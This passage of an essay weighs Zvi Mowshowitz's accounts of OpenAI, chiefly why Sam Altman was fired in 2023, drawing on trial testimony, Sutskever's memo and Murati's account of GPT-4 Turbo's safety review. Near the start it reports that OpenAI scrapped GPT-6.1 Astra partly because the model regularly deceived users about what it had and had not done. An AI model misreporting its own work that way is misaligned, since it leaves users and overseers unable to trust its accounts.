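Internal tests and products are also harder to separate than the calmer view suggests. Most of the activity in July came from a model that OpenAI had not released, but Greenblatt estimated that about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, the same week as the attack.

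Mowshowitz also predicted that evaluators would find behaviour in a GPT-5-level model that everyone had previously considered disqualifying, and that the company would promise safeguards and release the model anyway. OpenAI has since done the opposite at least once. The day before it introduced Dots, it announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered much better aligned.

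## How does the review read beside the firing of Sam Altman?

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his seat on the board and quit. By Sunday night the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November, and of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

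The directors said publicly that they fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Mowshowitz later attributed much of this silence to their wish to protect Murati, who had supplied a large part of their evidence.

### Did DevDay cause the firing?

With little information about why Altman was fired, people looked for a cause in recent events, and DevDay was the obvious candidate. The technology journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath reported that opposition to Altman's commercial strategy had reached a crisis point at the conference. Swisher's sources singled out the way Altman had introduced the GPT store.

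Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made a similar argument on Twitter, though he admitted he had no inside information. He called DevDay an embarrassment. OpenAI's early researchers had joined to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, and he imagined that a list of product updates would dismay them.

The theory was reasonable at the time, and Mowshowitz's first account of the crisis partly supports it. In *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, written before the crisis was resolved, he listed as a known fact that the directors thought Altman was moving too quickly, with too little concern for safety and too much focus on consumer products. DevDay would have illustrated all three concerns well.

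But the same post includes Shear's statement that he had checked the directors' reasons before taking the job, and that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted without their support for selling OpenAI's models. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the directors fired Altman over a product launch.

The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust", not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also judged that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

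Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Shear was relying on what the directors had told him, and Altman was running OpenAI again by the time it published the summary. OpenAI never released a full report. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker in April 2026, found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Some board members told the reporters that doubts about OpenAI's review might make another one necessary.

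The directors' distrust of Altman predates the conference, which is a better argument against the DevDay theory. Murati complained in writing about Altman's management on 30 September 2022, more than a year before the conference. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

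Sutskever had also first thought of removing Altman at least a year before the firing, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025 for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. Sutskever said he had not acted earlier because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several departures in 2023 left such a majority.

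Those departures explain the timing better than DevDay does. When the three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, he compiled a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

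Press reports differ on how long this took. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had gathered evidence for about a year. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* says he had thought about his concerns for a year, which fits the deposition better.

Toner told the same trial that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson' in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Commercial pressure was part of the background, and in her 2022 document Murati complained about Altman's attitude to a $100 million revenue target. DevDay may have annoyed people who were already unhappy, but it probably did little more.

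### The argument over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review

The conference has one documented link to the firing, which is a dispute in Sutskever's memo over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Swisher and Heath described a different link.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. In March 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from this review. OpenAI's top lawyer denied having said so.

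In the court record, OpenAI's own lawyer, Sarah Eddy, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo when she questioned Sutskever about a section of his memo headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the DSB is the deployment safety board. Sutskever's answers did little to support the case against Altman. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB's review, and he had not spoken to Kwon. All the screenshots in the section came from Mira Murati, and he had believed her.

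When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever said he had once thought he knew but now realized he did not. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati had that knowledge. On 6 May 2026 the jury in Musk v. Altman watched her video deposition, which Peters (2026) described in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, as far as she understood, she answered "No." She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

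Neither Peters nor Dupré (2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*) names the model when reporting this testimony. It is almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, because the people, the safety body and the supposed legal exemption all match those in Sutskever's memo.

Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it was. He might have misheard Kwon or taken a vague remark as permission, and Murati herself called the discrepancy "misalignment". But the directors had other reasons to doubt an innocent explanation, since they believed they had seen the same thing several times.

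The date of the exchange is uncertain. It must have come before Sutskever finished his memo, and so before 16 November 2023, when the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman. It probably also came before DevDay, since it concerned whether the model needed a review before release. But OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo only as a preview on 6 November, so the two executives could have been arguing later about a wider release.

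Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the deployment safety board, to be safe, but her reported testimony does not establish whether this happened before DevDay. If it did, the safeguard worked despite Altman's statement; otherwise, developers were already using the model when the safety board reviewed it.

Altman does not appear to have publicly answered this particular charge. On the witness stand on 12 May, he rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

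The federal court ruled against Musk, according to a headline listed with KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics*. The ruling does not vindicate Altman on GPT-4 Turbo, because the court could reject Musk's claim without deciding who was right about a conversation in 2023. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its commitments as a nonprofit, and his lawyers brought up the firing mainly to damage Altman's credibility, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes.

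### What else was out of sight

Mowshowitz could not have known any of this on 9 November 2023, because a product announcement would not reveal an argument between two executives. He could judge whether the products sounded useful or alarming, but he could not check whether the company had followed its own procedures before releasing them.

Two earlier episodes were just as invisible. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the deployment safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the required review was complete. The New Yorker reported that an employee told McCauley about this as she left a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

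Mowshowitz's two summaries of the India episode differ on Altman's role. In 2025, following Hagey, he wrote that Altman had allowed the test. In 2026, following The New Yorker, he attributed the test to someone at Microsoft and faulted Altman for not telling the directors. The second charge is milder but closer to what the directors complained about.

Some of OpenAI's public statements would have misled a careful reader. In mid-2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team. The team was to work out how to keep AI much smarter than people under control. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati, she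 told him to stop pressing because the promise had never been realistic.

Murati is therefore hard to treat as the heroine of this story. She defended one safety procedure but, by this account, dismissed a much larger safety commitment. She also helped remove Altman and then worked for his return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's explanation was that she had wanted Altman to stay and feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him.

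### How Mowshowitz's account developed

In *Facts from a Weekend*, Mowshowitz tried not to interpret much. He called the firing "massively botched" whatever the reasons for it, and warned that it was not purely a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to speed it up. Within days he concluded that Altman had misled the directors, mistreated staff, and deserved to lose his job, and he has held that view ever since.

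Mowshowitz restated this view in *OpenAI #12* (2025), after Hagey's article. He said the claim that "the safety people" had tried to destroy OpenAI was a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies. In his view, Altman's worst offence was lying to one director about another to gain control of the board, which had nothing to do with a model. After Toner published an article in October 2023 that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said. Mowshowitz thought this was enough to justify firing a chief executive, almost regardless of anything else.

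Mowshowitz was more forgiving about GPT-4 Turbo. He wrote that skipping the safety review was "not crazy", but that lying about the lawyer's opinion was "highly unacceptable". He did not explain his view on skipping the review. A likely reason is that OpenAI had already spent six months on the safety of GPT-4, and he regarded GPT-4 Turbo as an incremental improvement on it.

Murati's testimony a year later suggests that GPT-4 Turbo did get its review, so Mowshowitz was excusing a decision that OpenAI probably never carried out. The testimony doesn't affect his criticism of Altman, which concerns what Altman told Murati.

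In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz found The New Yorker's account consistent with his own and added only a handful of details. He was much harsher about the WilmerHale review, which he called "mostly fake". WilmerHale's summary supports his claim that the firing was not about product safety, but he does not trust the investigation, so his case has to rest on the directors, the memos and the reporting, which support much of it.

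Mowshowitz also had a stake in why Altman was fired. During the crisis he reported talk among investors and founders that the firing would discredit fears of AI like his for good, so an explanation based on ordinary misconduct was more convenient for him. This does not make the explanation wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the evidence against it.

### Is lying about a safety review a safety matter?

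The other reading of the same facts is that a safety review protects nobody if the chief executive can set it aside by reporting a legal opinion that no lawyer gave. The directors did not test models themselves, so they depended on Altman and his staff to tell them which models had been reviewed. By their account, he misinformed them about the GPT-4 enhancements and did not tell them about India. Toner made a similar argument in a 2024 podcast, complaining of inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

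The New Yorker quotes Sutskever, who also concluded that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". On this view, it matters little that GPT-4 Turbo was probably harmless, because the directors were worried about later, more powerful models and could not expect Altman to give a better account of those.

This reading can also fit the accounts of Shear and WilmerHale. Directors may have no objection to the safety of any particular product and still decide they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety.

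Much of the evidence counts against reading the firing as a dispute about safety. Murati, whom Altman had misinformed about GPT-4 Turbo, called her criticism of him "completely management related". Several of the other complaints had no direct connection with safety and might well get someone fired from an ordinary software company. They included Altman's undisclosed ownership of OpenAI's investment fund and his promise to two researchers that each could direct the company's research.

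Mowshowitz thinks any responsible board would have fired Altman, and he is probably right that the directors did not need a theory of AI risk to decide that. But he also wrote that Altman's behaviour left them no choice "as OpenAI's products got more impactful, and the stakes got higher". Here he concedes part of the opposing case, because the stakes he means include the danger of the technology. His distinction between lying and safety is convincing for the false report about McCauley, but much less so for GPT-4 Turbo, where the alleged lie was about whether a safety check applied.
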